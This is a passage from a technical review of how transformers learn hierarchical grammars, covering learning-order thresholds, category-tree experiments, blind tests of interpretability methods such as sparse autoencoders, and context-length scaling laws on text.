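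When Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta trained the table of scores with batches of two sentences and vocabularies of 128 to 512 symbols, learning times grew as the noise argument predicts in both regimes. They offer the argument only as a heuristic for transformers. On sparse grammars, the noise dominates only if the batch is no larger than v, and the two-level experiments used batches of 128 with at most 48 symbols. With batches that large, the argument predicts that learning time barely grows with v, so it does not explain why the measured exponent of 0.44 is close to 1/2.

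It also does not cover how the network learns to use the cousins. The cousins affect the last token only through the hidden symbols above them, and a table of scores for pairs of tokens cannot represent a hidden symbol. The exponent of about 3 has therefore been measured but not derived. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta leave open whether the correlations between tokens determine it, as they do in the Random Hierarchy Model. The exponent could also arise because the network learns about each of the v³ possible three-token contexts separately, which might take a time proportional to v³.

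### When a second layer helps

If a network learns a dense grammar by building on hidden symbols, it may need enough layers to represent them. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta tested this by training one-layer and two-layer transformers on the same grammars, so that neither could benefit from an easier random draw of the rules.

At β = 2, the two networks' curves were indistinguishable early in training. Later, the two-layer network reached the full-context floor, while the one-layer network stalled above it. At β = 6, the curves were nearly the same throughout.

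Their explanation is that a dense grammar requires the network to combine two hidden symbols, which takes a second layer, whereas a sparse one requires no intermediate representation. Memorisation would explain the sparse result equally well. If each symbol had only two rules, a four-token sentence would involve three binary choices once the root is chosen, giving eight sentences per root. With 48 possible roots, the language would have at most 384 sentences. A network could memorise them all, and the loss would fall in one descent because there would be no separate levels to learn.

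The comparison at β = 2 is more informative because the one-layer network failed at the stage where the hidden symbols should matter. But β = 2 is the boundary between the regimes, and there was no such comparison on the dense grammar with β = 1.2, where the plateau is longest. The networks at β = 2 were also smaller than those at β = 6.

### Fewer rules bring the thresholds closer together

The Random Hierarchy Model may explain why sparse grammars have no plateau, although none of these papers states this explicitly. Its thresholds for successive levels are a factor of m² apart. With two rules per symbol (m = 2) instead of eight, the worked grammar (v = 32, s = 2) would have its three thresholds at about 68, 273 and 1,090 examples. Steps this close together would be hard to distinguish in a loss curve because each takes time to complete. With a single rule per symbol, all three thresholds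 coincide at 33.

Replacing m with the effective number of rules M predicts the right trend for the RLM. In a dense grammar, M grows with the vocabulary size v, so the levels should move further apart. In a sparse grammar, M barely changes as v grows, so the distance between levels should stay about the same.

The growth rates fit less well. At β = 1.2, M² grows as v^2.56, but the measured ratio between the two learning times grows as about v^2.04. At β = 2, the limiting formula predicts no growth, but the measured ratio grows as v^1.33. The second mismatch may be partly due to the small vocabularies, which make the change at β = 2 gradual.

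In the Random Hierarchy Model, every pair of symbols has at most one parent, which limits the number of rules per symbol, m, to the vocabulary size, v, when s is 2. A grammar with β = 1.2 and v = 48 has about 142 effective rules per symbol, three times that limit. A typical pair therefore has about three plausible parents, and a network can't identify the parent from the pair alone. The threshold formula doesn't apply to such a grammar, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

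The two theories also deal with different quantities. The Random Hierarchy Model's thresholds are the amounts of data a network needs. The sparse RLM experiments use only 48 symbols with a few rules each, so one batch of 128 sentences contains most of the common rules, and data can hardly be scarce after a few steps. The learning time probably reflects how quickly Adam can change the weights, which would also help explain why the network learns to use the sibling and the cousins together.

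### Common and rare rules

In a sparse RLM, the rare rules are so improbable that a network can ignore them with little effect on its loss. In natural data the tail is heavier, and many individually rare words or constructions together make up a large part of the text. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied this case by changing the rule probabilities at one level of a Random Hierarchy Model. They ranked the m rules of each symbol and gave the k-th rule a probability

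f_k ∝ k^−(1+α)

A larger α gives more of the probability to the most common rules. In most of the calculations for token prediction, the rules at level 1, directly above the tokens, have unequal probabilities, and the rules at higher levels are equally probable.

To predict the last token from its siblings, a network has to learn the strings that level-1 rules produce. It can only memorise them, because there are no hidden symbols below them to make the task easier. A string produced by the k-th rule of a given symbol appears at a given position in about f_k/v of the sentences, so the network needs about v/f_k examples to learn it.

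For cousins whose common ancestor with the last token is at level l, the strength of the correlation also depends on which rule produced them. Repeating the comparison of signal with sampling noise gives a threshold for each rank k, for l of 2 or more:

P_l,k = v m^(2l−3) / [(1 − m/v^(s−1)) × f_k × Σ f_j²]

The sum over all m rules measures how concentrated their probabilities are. It is 1 if a single rule has all the probability and 1/m if all the rules are equally likely, in which case the formula reduces to the usual threshold.

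The next table applies these formulas to the grammar with v = 32, m = 8, s = 2, L = 3 and α = 1. The most common rule has a probability of about 65% and the rarest about 1%.

| Level of the common ancestor | Examples needed for the most common rule | Examples needed for the rarest rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 3,100 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 72,000 |
| 3 | 72,000 | 4.6 million |

Among rules of the same rank, lower levels still come first, but the levels overlap across ranks. With 2,000 examples, a network could use cousins that the most common rule produced, but it would not yet know all the pairs that can contain the last token. The rarest pairs at level 2 become detectable at about the same time as the most common pairs at level 3. If the rules were equally probable, every level-2 pair would need about 21,800 examples, so unequal probabilities lead the network to learn common pairs earlier and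 rare ones later.

Levels overlap when the spread within a level is greater than the distance between levels. The rarest rule needs m^(1+α) times as many examples as the most common one, while successive levels from 2 upwards are a factor of m² apart. These levels therefore overlap when α is greater than 1 and just touch when it equals 1. Levels 1 and 2 are closer together, by a factor of about 23 in this example, so they start to overlap at a lower α.

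Cagnetta and colleagues checked the prediction for level 1 by training one-layer transformers on a grammar with only one level, with v = 128 and m = 32. With rules of unequal probability, the loss began to fall when the training set had about v examples, which is when the most common pairs become learnable. It then approached its floor gradually rather than in a step, with the excess loss falling as P^(−α/(1+α)).

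If every level is spread out like this and the slopes overlap, the whole curve should look smooth even though the network is still learning a hierarchy. Something similar may happen in real text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) found in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that each context length has its own data threshold and the total loss falls as a smooth power law.

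Unequal rules at level 1 do not change how fast the loss falls over many levels. The thresholds still grow by a factor of m² per level, and the entropy floors approach their limit at the same rate. For v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, the excess loss should fall roughly as P^(−1/3). Four-layer transformers trained on four-level grammars followed this slope, whatever the value of α.

This held even when each level-1 symbol had only one rule. The formula then gives thresholds of about 341 examples for level 2 and 21,800 for level 3, still a factor of 64 apart, because the higher levels have eight equally probable rules each. Making only the bottom level sparse therefore doesn't merge the thresholds of the levels above it. In the sparse RLM, by contrast, every level is sparse.

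In root classification, by contrast, the levels still become learnable together when rule probabilities are unequal, but only for sentences made up of sufficiently common pairs. With equally likely rules, all levels in the worked grammar share a threshold of 16,384 examples. With α = 1 at level 1, each rule has its own threshold, from about 3,100 examples for the most common to 200,000 for the rarest. A network that knew only the most common rule for each symbol would recognise about 65% of individual pairs, but all four pairs in only 18% of sentences.

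The classification error therefore falls gradually, as P^(−α/(1+α)), after a long initial period whose length depends on the hierarchy. Convolutional networks trained on grammars with two and three levels matched this prediction closely, and moving the unequal rules to a different level made little difference.

All these calculations assume that only one level has rules with unequal probabilities. If every level did, the probability of a string would be a product of several unequal factors, which would probably make the levels overlap more. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold in that case, but they did not test this.

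A loss curve without plateaus can therefore mean either that the network learned all the levels in one short descent, as on the sparse RLM, or that it is learning them in order over a long period, with the rare rules of each level overlapping the common rules of the next. With a known grammar, one can tell these apart by grouping the test sentences by how common their rules are and plotting the loss for each group. If the levels only overlap, the group curves should show steps that are not visible in the average.

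## Category trees, where broad distinctions come first

The hierarchies in the experiments so far were trees of parts. When the hierarchy is a tree of kinds, transformers seem to learn it in the opposite order, separating broad classes of tokens before narrow ones. Wang and colleagues report this for a small synthetic grammar. Their main measurement could not have shown narrow classes separating first, but their other results also suggest that broad classes come first, as does some work on real text. There is also a mathematical reason to expect this order.

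### A grammar of nested classes

Every core sentence in this grammar has four tokens, one from each of the classes M, N, P and Q, in that order. (M and P are names of classes here, not numbers of rules or examples.) Each of these broad classes has 40 tokens. N, P and Q each divide into two middle classes of 20, such as Q1 and Q2. The middle classes of P and Q divide again into narrow classes of 10, such as Q11 and Q12. Only four combinations are legal:

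- M N1 P11 Q11
- M N1 P12 Q12
- M N2 P21 Q21
- M N2 P22 Q22

Each combination gives 40 × 20 × 10 × 10 = 80,000 sentences, so there are 320,000 in all. Wang and colleagues also add a token from a separate class of ten at the start or end of each sentence. It carries no information about the other tokens in the sentence, but it shifts their positions, so the network cannot classify tokens by position alone.

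Wang and colleagues trained 100 transformers to predict the next token, each from different initial weights. Each network had only one layer, one attention head and four numbers to represent each token. At regular checkpoints, they gave each network the first three core tokens of sentences outside the training set and recorded its predictions for the Q token.

The score for a class is its probability mass, the sum of the probabilities that the network gives to its tokens. After M N1 P11, the broad target is Q, the middle target is Q1 and the narrow target is Q11. Averaged over the 100 networks, probability mass rose first for the broad class, then for the middle class, then for the narrow one. The same happened when Wang and colleagues kept Q last but put M, N and P in each of the six possible orders, with ten networks for each.

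### Why the curves could not have come out in reverse

Every token in Q11 is also in Q1, and every token in Q1 is also in Q, so the mass of Q is always at least that of Q1, which is at least that of Q11. If a class counts as learned once its mass reaches a given threshold, the broad class will reach any given threshold before the narrow one or at the same time. The nested entropy floors have the same problem. Repeating the experiment 100 times, or with six word orders, doesn't help, because the inequality holds in every run.

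The curves also start at different heights. The vocabulary has 170 tokens and an end marker, so a network that guesses uniformly assigns about 23% probability to Q, 12% to Q1 and 6% to Q11. If the network then went straight from guessing to predicting Q11, all three curves would rise together, and the curve for Q would stay on top until the end.

The inequality doesn't determine the size of the gaps. A network that has learned only that some Q token comes next gives 100% to Q, 50% to Q1 and 25% to Q11. If the curves stay near those values for a while, that is evidence that the network learned the broad class first.

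A better measure divides the mass of each class by the mass of the class that directly contains it. Middle mass divided by broad mass shows whether the network puts more mass on Q1 than on Q2, and narrow mass divided by middle mass shows whether it puts more on Q11 than on Q12. Both ratios are 1/2 at chance level, and either can rise first. The table gives the values after M N1 P11 for five imaginary networks.

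| What the network has learned | Broad mass | Middle mass | Narrow mass | Middle ÷ broad | Narrow ÷ middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A Q token comes next | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It comes from Q1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| It comes from Q11 or Q21 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| It comes from Q11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth network confuses P11 with P21 but never with P12, so it has learned a narrow distinction before the middle one. This is clear from the ratios but barely visible in the raw masses, where the narrow curve has only reached the level of the middle one.

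Even the ratios are not enough to fully confirm the conservative path, in which a learner first forms the narrow classes and later groups Q11 with Q12 because they are alike. A network that correctly predicts Q11 scores 1 on both ratios whether or not it has grouped the two. Checking for the grouping requires looking at how the network represents the tokens.

### Evidence that could have gone the other way

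Wang and colleagues give two further results that the inequality does not guarantee. The first is one network's ranking of next tokens at step 15,000, after a sentence beginning M N1 P11. The 40 most probable tokens were exactly the 40 Q tokens, but the four narrow classes were mixed together, with some tokens from Q12, Q21 and Q22 ranked above some from Q11, even though tokens from those three classes never follow P11 in the training data. A network that learned narrow classes first would have put the ten Q11 tokens at the top. This is good evidence that the broad distinction came first for that network and that kind of sentence. An average over all 100 networks would be more convincing, and the ranking doesn't show whether the middle or the narrow distinction came next.

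The second result comes from a separate run of 150,000 steps. Wang and colleagues compressed the vectors for the P and Q tokens at each checkpoint from four dimensions to two. They used the same compression for every checkpoint so that the plots were comparable. By step 24,000 the P tokens had separated from the Q tokens, but no groups were visible within either class. The middle classes were visible by step 69,000 and the narrow ones by step 134,000.

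The vectors might instead have formed eight small clusters that only later merged into larger ones, so the picture supports the broad-first order better than the probability curves do. But it comes from a single run, and someone judged by eye when the clusters appeared. Using only four numbers per token may also have made it hard for the network to separate small groups before large ones.

In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) worked with real text and used a measure that avoids the nesting problem. They examined 450 training checkpoints of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They compared verbs such as "give" and "sell", which take a recipient after "to", with verbs such as "go" and "walk", which take a destination. For every pair of verbs, they measured how much the model's predictions for the noun after "to the" differed.

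The verb classes separated about 50 steps before the verbs within them did. If the model had learned each verb separately, verbs within a class would have begun to differ before the classes were clearly different. For two other classes, whose verbs take "with", the classes and the verbs within them began to separate at the same time. Verbs within a class continued to move apart until the end of training.

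Jian and Manning also applied the measure to a simple learner that only counts which words occur near each verb. In this learner, the verbs in the "give" class first moved apart, then came together as the counts grew, and the two classes separated only after that. So the measure can detect the conservative path when a learner follows it. The lead of 50 steps is less certain, because a statistical test that pools many verbs may detect a small difference between classes before differences between individual verbs become detectable. The experiment covers only two levels, the class and the verb.

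### Why networks learn broad distinctions faster

The mathematical explanation is older than these experiments. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied a network that receives the identity of an item, such as a canary, and has to predict the item's properties. The network is linear, so it only multiplies its input by tables of weights. It has two such tables in a row, the minimum for a deep network.

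The important data are the correlations between items and properties. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the table of these correlations into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the items, such as animals against plants, with a pattern across the properties. The mode's singular value s measures how much of the table the mode accounts for.

One of their examples has four items (a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose) and seven properties. All four items share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one of its own. Apart from a common factor, the singular values are √7 for what all four have in common, √3 for animals against plants, and 1 each for canary against salmon and oak against rose. The distinction between animals and plants has a larger singular value than the two finer ones because it reflects the properties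 shared within each group as well as the individual ones.

Let a be the strength with which the network has learned a mode, starting from a small value ε. With small initial weights, uncorrelated inputs and a low learning rate, it follows

τ × da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. While a is small, it grows like compound interest, at a rate proportional to s. The network has nearly learned the mode after

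t ≈ (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

Learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s, so in the example the distinction between canary and salmon takes about 1.7 times as long to learn as the one between animals and plants.

The compound growth comes from having two tables of weights. The update to each table is proportional to the weights in the other, so a mode that has small weights in both hardly changes at first. With a single table, the equation is τ × da/dt = s − a. A stronger mode then grows faster but has a larger value to reach, so the network learns all modes at about the same time.

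To show that the order holds beyond one example, Saxe and colleagues generated properties on a tree much like the species tree Mossel started with. Each property starts at the root with one of two values and has a small chance of flipping on every branch. They proved that broader distinctions have larger singular values in this setup. If every node has the same number of children, the learning time grows exponentially with depth.

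But a category tree doesn't guarantee that broad distinctions are learned first. Saxe and colleagues also constructed cases in which classes at a middle or low level are so unlike one another that their similarity is negative. The distinctions at that level then have the largest singular values, and a deep linear network learns them first.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, applied the theory to language modelling. Their table records which words can follow which contexts. They trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". After 20 passes through the data, the transformer distinguished contexts that fit animals from those that fit plants. It learned finer classes, such as organisms that live in water, between passes 40 and 200. It used 128 numbers per token, which makes it less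 likely that the order in the M-N-P-Q experiment resulted from using only four numbers per token.

Their proof, however, applies to squared error, and language models train on cross-entropy. Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw the same order in experiments with cross-entropy but left the proof to future work.

English seems to have the statistics that the theory requires. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by kind. Words closer together in WordNet tend to occur near each other more often. Nava and Wyart proved that if this tendency is positive and falls steadily with distance, the strongest modes split the broad branches of the tree and weaker ones split the finer branches. They found this pattern in simple word vectors and in those of Gemma 2B, a language model. Their result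 concerns finished models, so it supports the premise about singular values but not the order of learning.

### The singular values of the M-N-P-Q grammar

Wang and colleagues' grammar is simple enough that we can calculate singular values by hand, though they do not calculate them. One example is predicting the Q token from the three core tokens before it, ignoring the extra token at the edge.

The table for P and Q gives the probability that each P token occurs with each Q token, which is 1/400 if their narrow classes match and 0 otherwise. The nonzero entries therefore form four 10 × 10 blocks, each contributing a singular value of 10 × 1/400 = 1/40. Because these values are equal, we can combine the blocks into four other modes of the same strength: one represents a Q token coming next, and the others distinguish Q1 from Q2, Q11 from Q12, and Q21 from Q22. So the P token alone doesn't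 favour learning the broad class before the middle distinction, or the middle distinction before the narrow ones.

The other two tokens make the difference. The table for N and Q has two blocks of 20 × 20 entries of 1/800, which again gives singular values of 1/40, but only for the first two modes. An N1 token shows that the last token is in Q1 but not whether it is in Q11 or Q12. The table for M and Q has a single block and supports only the first mode. If the network receives the three tokens as separate inputs, the squares of the singular values add up:

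| Distinction | Tokens that support it | Singular value | Predicted learning time, relative to the first | Step at which clusters were visible | Relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q or another class | M, N, P | √3/40 | 1 | 24,000 | 1 |
| Q1 or Q2 | N, P | √2/40 | 1.2 | 69,000 | 2.9 |
| Q11 or Q12, Q21 or Q22 | P | 1/40 | 1.7 | 134,000 | 5.6 |

The stages occur in the predicted order. The predicted order also doesn't depend on the order of M, N and P in the sentence, which agrees with the experiments on the six word orders. But the observed stages are much further apart than predicted, so the calculation explains why the middle distinction should have a head start, but not why it is so long. Some discrepancy is unsurprising, since a transformer is not a linear network, has to learn where to attend, and trains on the other positions as well. The N and P tokens are also correlated,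 which breaks an assumption of the exact solution, though this matters little in the early phase, when growth depends only on the table of inputs and outputs.

It also shows that N is the only reason the middle classes exist. Without N, nothing in the sentences would make P11 more like P12 than like P21, and the grammar would have four unrelated narrow classes. Broader distinctions in this grammar are therefore also supported by more tokens, so we can't tell from the experiment whether breadth or token count determined the order.

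One could separate the effects of breadth and strength by making some sentences more common than others. If 80% of the training sentences contained N1 and only 20% contained N2, then by the same calculation the mode for Q11 against Q12 would be about 2.6 times as strong as the mode the network needs to predict Q2 tokens. If strength determines the order of learning, the network should learn the narrow distinction in the common branch before the middle class of the rare branch. If breadth determines it, the network should learn both middle classes first.

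### Opposite orders, perhaps for the same reason

None of this contradicts the bottom-up learning order in the Random Hierarchy Model, which is a tree of parts. The M-N-P-Q sentences have no phrases inside phrases, so they can't show whether a network learns short stretches before long ones.

One possible explanation for both orders is that networks learn the strongest statistical signal first. In a Random Hierarchy Model, the signal weakens with each level up because the contributions of different parents mostly cancel. In a tree of kinds, the tokens in a broad class usually contribute to the distinction in the same direction, so their contributions add up and the signal tends to be strongest at the top.

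This is not yet a theory, because "strength" means different things in the two cases. The thresholds of the Random Hierarchy Model come from comparing a correlation with sampling noise, and they predict how much data a network needs. Saxe and colleagues average the noise away and predict how many steps learning takes. Nobody has yet put the two measures of strength on a common scale.

A stronger signal isn't always learned faster, either. In a linear network with a single table of weights, a weaker signal pushes the weights less, but they also have a shorter distance to move, so the two effects cancel out. The same cancellation occurs in Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta's argument about Adam and dense grammars, which also concerns a single table of scores.

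The choice of optimiser may matter even more. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) compares several optimisers on a linear model with some classes more common than others. Gradient descent learned the dominant modes first. Muon, which roughly equalises the modes within each update, learned them all at the same rate. Adam behaved more like Muon than like gradient descent. Wang and colleagues do not name their optimiser. If it was Adam, the equations for gradient descent may match the order of learning without correctly explaining it. Training the same networks with all three optimisers would be an easy check.

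A harder test would combine the two hierarchies, for example in a Random Hierarchy Model whose tokens also fall into nested classes. A network could then learn the broad class of a distant token before or after the narrow class of a nearby one. A theory based on strength would have to predict which comes first, and none of the experiments described here uses a grammar that could test that prediction.

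## Testing an interpretability method on a grammar, and what carries over to text

Experimenters can also use these grammars, whose levels transformers learn in different orders, to test methods meant to show when each concept appeared in an ordinary language model.

### A blind test

Suppose a method takes a series of checkpoints from one training run and returns the order in which the model learned things. It could be a probe, a measure based on the model's predictions, or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is a small network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. One can test it in four steps:

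1. Train a transformer on a known grammar and save checkpoints throughout training.
2. Use truncated oracles and entropy floors to find out when the network's predictions began to depend on each level. Record the answer before running the method.
3. Give the checkpoints to someone who hasn't seen that answer, and have them run the method.
4. Compare the two orders.

Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss early learning. On the dense grammar of Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, the second descent comes about a thousand times later than the first. If training stopped soon after the second descent, checkpoints at every 10% of the run would all come after the first descent. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the three kinds of class separated much closer together in time, so the same spacing would have been enough. Saving each checkpoint at about 1.5 times the step number of the previous one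 would cover both cases, and a run of 150,000 steps would need only about 30 checkpoints.

Step 3 is harder than it sounds because an SAE returns features rather than levels, so someone has to decide which feature corresponds to which hidden symbol. They should do this on the final checkpoint, before they see when each feature appeared, since otherwise they could choose a feature because it appeared when they expected. Training a probe requires labels for the hidden symbols, so whoever trains it has to know the tree. They can still be blind to the order in which the levels are learned, because dense and sparse grammars can have trees of the same shape.

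The method can disagree with the oracles and still be correct, because the oracles show when a level began to affect predictions, and a network may represent a hidden symbol before it makes much use of it. If the method gives an earlier date than the oracles, intervening on the feature can help settle which is right. If the method gives a much later date, it has probably missed something the network was already using.

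### How much a correct order proves

A simple score for agreement between two orders is Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal. With few levels, though, a method can get a high score by luck.

| Levels | Possible orders | Chance of guessing the exact order | Chance of getting at most one pair wrong |
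|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 6 | 17% | 50% |
| 4 | 24 | 4% | 17% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.8% | 4% |

One correct order on a three-level grammar is therefore weak evidence. Four levels are better, but only if the method gets every pair right.

Repeating the test on several grammars guards against random guessing, since a method that guessed would get the order right on three three-level grammars only once in 216 attempts. But a faulty method is more likely to have a fixed bias, which repetition can miss. For example, a method that always returns the bottom-up order will pass on every dense constituency grammar.

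Such a bias can be unintentional. A low-level symbol depends on fewer tokens than a high-level one, so the probe itself can more easily compute it from a poor representation. Low-level symbols are also more common. An eight-token sentence with two children per symbol has four level-1 symbols and only one root, so an SAE gets four times as many examples of level 1 as of the root. A method can also be biased the other way, because a broad class always has at least as much total probability as any narrow class inside it.

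### Control grammars

The test set therefore needs grammars with different learning orders, and some data in which a level is missing.

| Training data | Expected result | Fault that it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Dense grammar, tree of parts | Lower level first, by a wide margin | The method can't detect an order |
| Sparse grammar, tree of parts | Both levels at about the same time | The method always puts the lower level first |
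| Nested word classes | Broad classes first | The method always puts narrow classes first |
| Tree of parts with a strong link through the root | Higher level first | The method assumes that small parts come first |
| Filtered sentences | No level between the cut and the root | The method supplies the structure itself |

Rank correlation doesn't work on the sparse grammar, because there is no true order to match. Comparing the sizes of the gaps between learning times works better. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta found that the two learning times differed only by a small factor on the sparse grammar, so the method should also give a small factor. Allowing ties also makes the right answer harder to guess, since three levels then have 13 possible orderings and four have 75.

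The nested word classes are not enough as a top-down control, because they form a tree of kinds. A method could return "small parts first" for every tree of parts and "broad classes first" for every tree of kinds, and still pass. The set should include a tree of parts that networks learn from the top. One candidate is the earlier grammar in which the third token always matches the first. The two roots are still equally likely, but the other rules now have unequal probabilities, which also links siblings:

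- F → X X and G → Y Y
- X → a c with probability 0.6, or a d with probability 0.4
- Y → b c with probability 0.4, or b d with probability 0.6

The correlation is 0.25 between the first and third tokens and 0.05 between siblings. The number of examples needed to detect a correlation grows with the inverse of its square, so the sibling link should take about 25 times as much data to detect. This is a prediction, and the experimenter would have to confirm the learning order with oracles before using the grammar as a control. That would take many test sentences, because knowing the sibling link lowers the loss on the last token by only about 0.03 bits.

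For the missing level, one can use the filtered sentences of Garnier-Brun and colleagues, which lack the levels between a chosen height and the root. The cut should be well below the root. When they cut just one level below it, the attention maps looked much like those for complete sentences, which they explain by noting that this filter leaves the shape of the tree unchanged and alters only the probabilities of the first step. A method that gave nearly the same result for these filtered sentences as for complete ones would not necessarily be wrong.

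A network that is certain to contain the hidden symbols is also useful for testing. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs one by hand for grammars of fixed depth in which no symbol can contain another copy of itself, and each hidden symbol has a known vector in the network's activity. A method that misses a symbol in this network has failed, whereas in a trained network the symbol might not exist in the expected form.

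A handmade network has no training history, but an experimenter could build an artificial one. They know every token's ancestors, so they could create a series of checkpoints, adding a vector for one level at a time, in any of the 24 possible orders of four levels. This would test only whether the method can recover an order known to be present, but a method that failed would not be worth trying on a trained network.

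### What tests on formal languages have found

Several studies have tested SAEs on formal languages, though none of those described here scored learning order. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), Menon, Krueger and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on three grammars: matched brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, and simple English sentences. More than 99% of the strings the transformers generated were valid. Menon and colleagues then trained SAEs on the first layer's output.

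Several SAE features matched the grammars. On the bracket language, one feature responded only when the number of open brackets was above a threshold, and others matched opening brackets with their closing partners. On arithmetic, a feature responded when exactly one more expression was needed to complete the string. On English, the SAEs had features for every part of speech.

These successes depended heavily on how Menon and colleagues trained the SAEs. The good features came from SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active and set the rest to zero. SAEs that instead penalized the total activity of the features, the more common choice at the time, consistently failed to produce interpretable features. The scaling of the data also mattered. When Menon and colleagues replaced the English model's activity with the reconstruction from a fixed-number SAE, 92% of the model's output was still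 valid without rescaling, but only 0.4% was valid when they rescaled both the input and the reconstruction. A researcher who uses the same SAE settings for every checkpoint might therefore mistake a poor fit at some checkpoints for the absence of a concept.

Finding a feature also didn't mean that the model used it. Menon and colleagues gave the arithmetic model incomplete strings and held the "one more expression" feature at its maximum, at zero or at the negative of its maximum. The model still produced the correct number of expressions each time. Holding the adjective feature at different values also had essentially no effect on the English model's output. A method that records when such features appear in training may be tracking something the model doesn't use to make predictions, so the order it gives needn't match the order found with the oracles.

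Menon and colleagues then added a term to the SAE's training that rewards features with predictable effects on the output. The adjective feature now made nouns more likely, as it should. But the new SAEs learned features only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, the parts of speech whose possible next words are the same wherever they occur. They learned none for brackets or arithmetic, where the model has to combine information from several tokens. This would seriously bias a test of learning order, because the higher levels of a tree also depend on several tokens.

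*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compares several types of SAE on the same English grammar. The parts of speech formed separate clusters in the transformer's activity, but in every type of SAE except SpaDE, some features for different parts of speech were active together. The clusters also differed in complexity, so SAEs with a fixed number of active features needed different numbers for different parts of speech. With one fixed number, a simple part of speech might seem to be learned before a complex one just because the SAE describes it better.

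All these experiments used finished models. To follow a concept through training, we also have to recognise the same feature at different checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found two problems with this in Pythia-160M, a small language model with public checkpoints. An SAE fitted to the final checkpoint reconstructed early ones badly, so a feature that seems missing early on may only have had a different form. Separate SAEs for 32 checkpoints each fitted their own checkpoint, but features with the same number in successive SAEs were unrelated.

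Crosscoders, the method used in *Crosscoding Through Time*, avoid the second problem by learning one list of features for several checkpoints together. Each checkpoint has its own weights for translating between its activity and the shared list, and the size of a feature's weights indicates how strongly that checkpoint represents it. Crosscoders are therefore a natural candidate for the blind test. The same person could run one on both grammars and see whether the results show a wide gap between levels for the dense grammar and a small one for the sparse grammar.

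*Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents 35 language models trained on real text and designed so that a known, fixed number of neurons is active at a time, with checkpoints at every 10% of training. The active neurons are known exactly, so researchers can check whether an SAE has found them. But the hierarchy of the text is unknown, so researchers can't use these models to check whether a method has put the text's levels in the right order.

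### From training data to usable context

The theory of learning order has been easier to test on text than the methods have, because part of it does not mention a tree. Cagnetta and Wyart conjectured that the link between training set size and usable context also holds for text. If the correlation between two tokens falls with their distance t as t^(−β), setting it equal to the sampling noise gives

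usable context ∝ P^(1/z), with z = 2β

They tested this on lines from Shakespeare's plays and on Wikipedia articles, using a little over a million characters, each treated as a token. The correlations in Shakespeare fell with an exponent β of about 1.4, so z was about 2.8. They then trained three-layer transformers with context windows of different lengths. As expected, the loss levelled off for each window, and it did so at larger training sets for longer windows.

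For a stricter test, they divided the training set size by t^z for each window length t and rescaled the loss to match. The learning curves for different window lengths then fell on top of one another, for both Shakespeare and Wikipedia. This was not guaranteed, because they had calculated z by counting pairs of characters, not by fitting the curves.

In a 2026 follow-up, Cagnetta and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2 and LLaMA on two larger datasets, TinyStories and WikiText-103 (a collection of Wikipedia articles), using ordinary tokens instead of characters. The learning curves for different context lengths again collapsed onto a single curve.

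| Data | β | z | Increase in data needed to double the usable context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked Random Hierarchy Model (m = 8, s = 2) | 3 | 6 | 64 times |
| Shakespeare, characters | 1.4 | 2.8 | 7 times |
| TinyStories, tokens | 0.88 | 1.8 | 3.4 times |
| WikiText-103, tokens | 0.94 | 1.9 | 3.7 times |

They also predicted how fast the total loss should fall. The average uncertainty about the next token decreases as the context gets longer, and its distance from the final value falls as n^(−γ) for a context of n tokens. They measured γ as about 0.33 on TinyStories and 0.27 on WikiText. Combining this with the growth of usable context gives

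excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The exponent is 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText, so ten times as much data should remove about 35% of the excess loss on the first and 28% on the second. The measured learning curves matched both predictions within the margin of error over most of the range tested.

This is good evidence for the conjecture, with some reservations. Nobody can measure γ by counting, because long contexts almost never repeat, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained models. This means the prediction is not fully independent of the kind of curve it predicts, although different architectures, including some that are not transformers, gave consistent values. On WikiText, the correlations follow one power law only up to about 32 tokens and a different one after that. Even with the largest training sets, only a few tens of tokens of context were useful,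 a few sentences at most. It is not yet known whether the same law holds for models with trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

### A longer range is not an order of concepts

These experiments on text show that a model trained on more data can use more distant tokens, but not that it learns phrases before clauses, or simple concepts before abstract ones. With a Random Hierarchy Model, we can infer which level a trained model has reached from how distant the tokens it can use are, but the experiments on text measure only the distance.

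The range of context a model uses can also grow when the data have no hierarchy. Cagnetta and colleagues cite work by Yüksel and colleagues on high-order Markov chains, in which each token depends directly on a fixed number of earlier ones. If the dependence is weaker for tokens further back, models learn to use nearby tokens before distant ones. Such data have no hidden symbols, so a growing range doesn't show that a model has found any.

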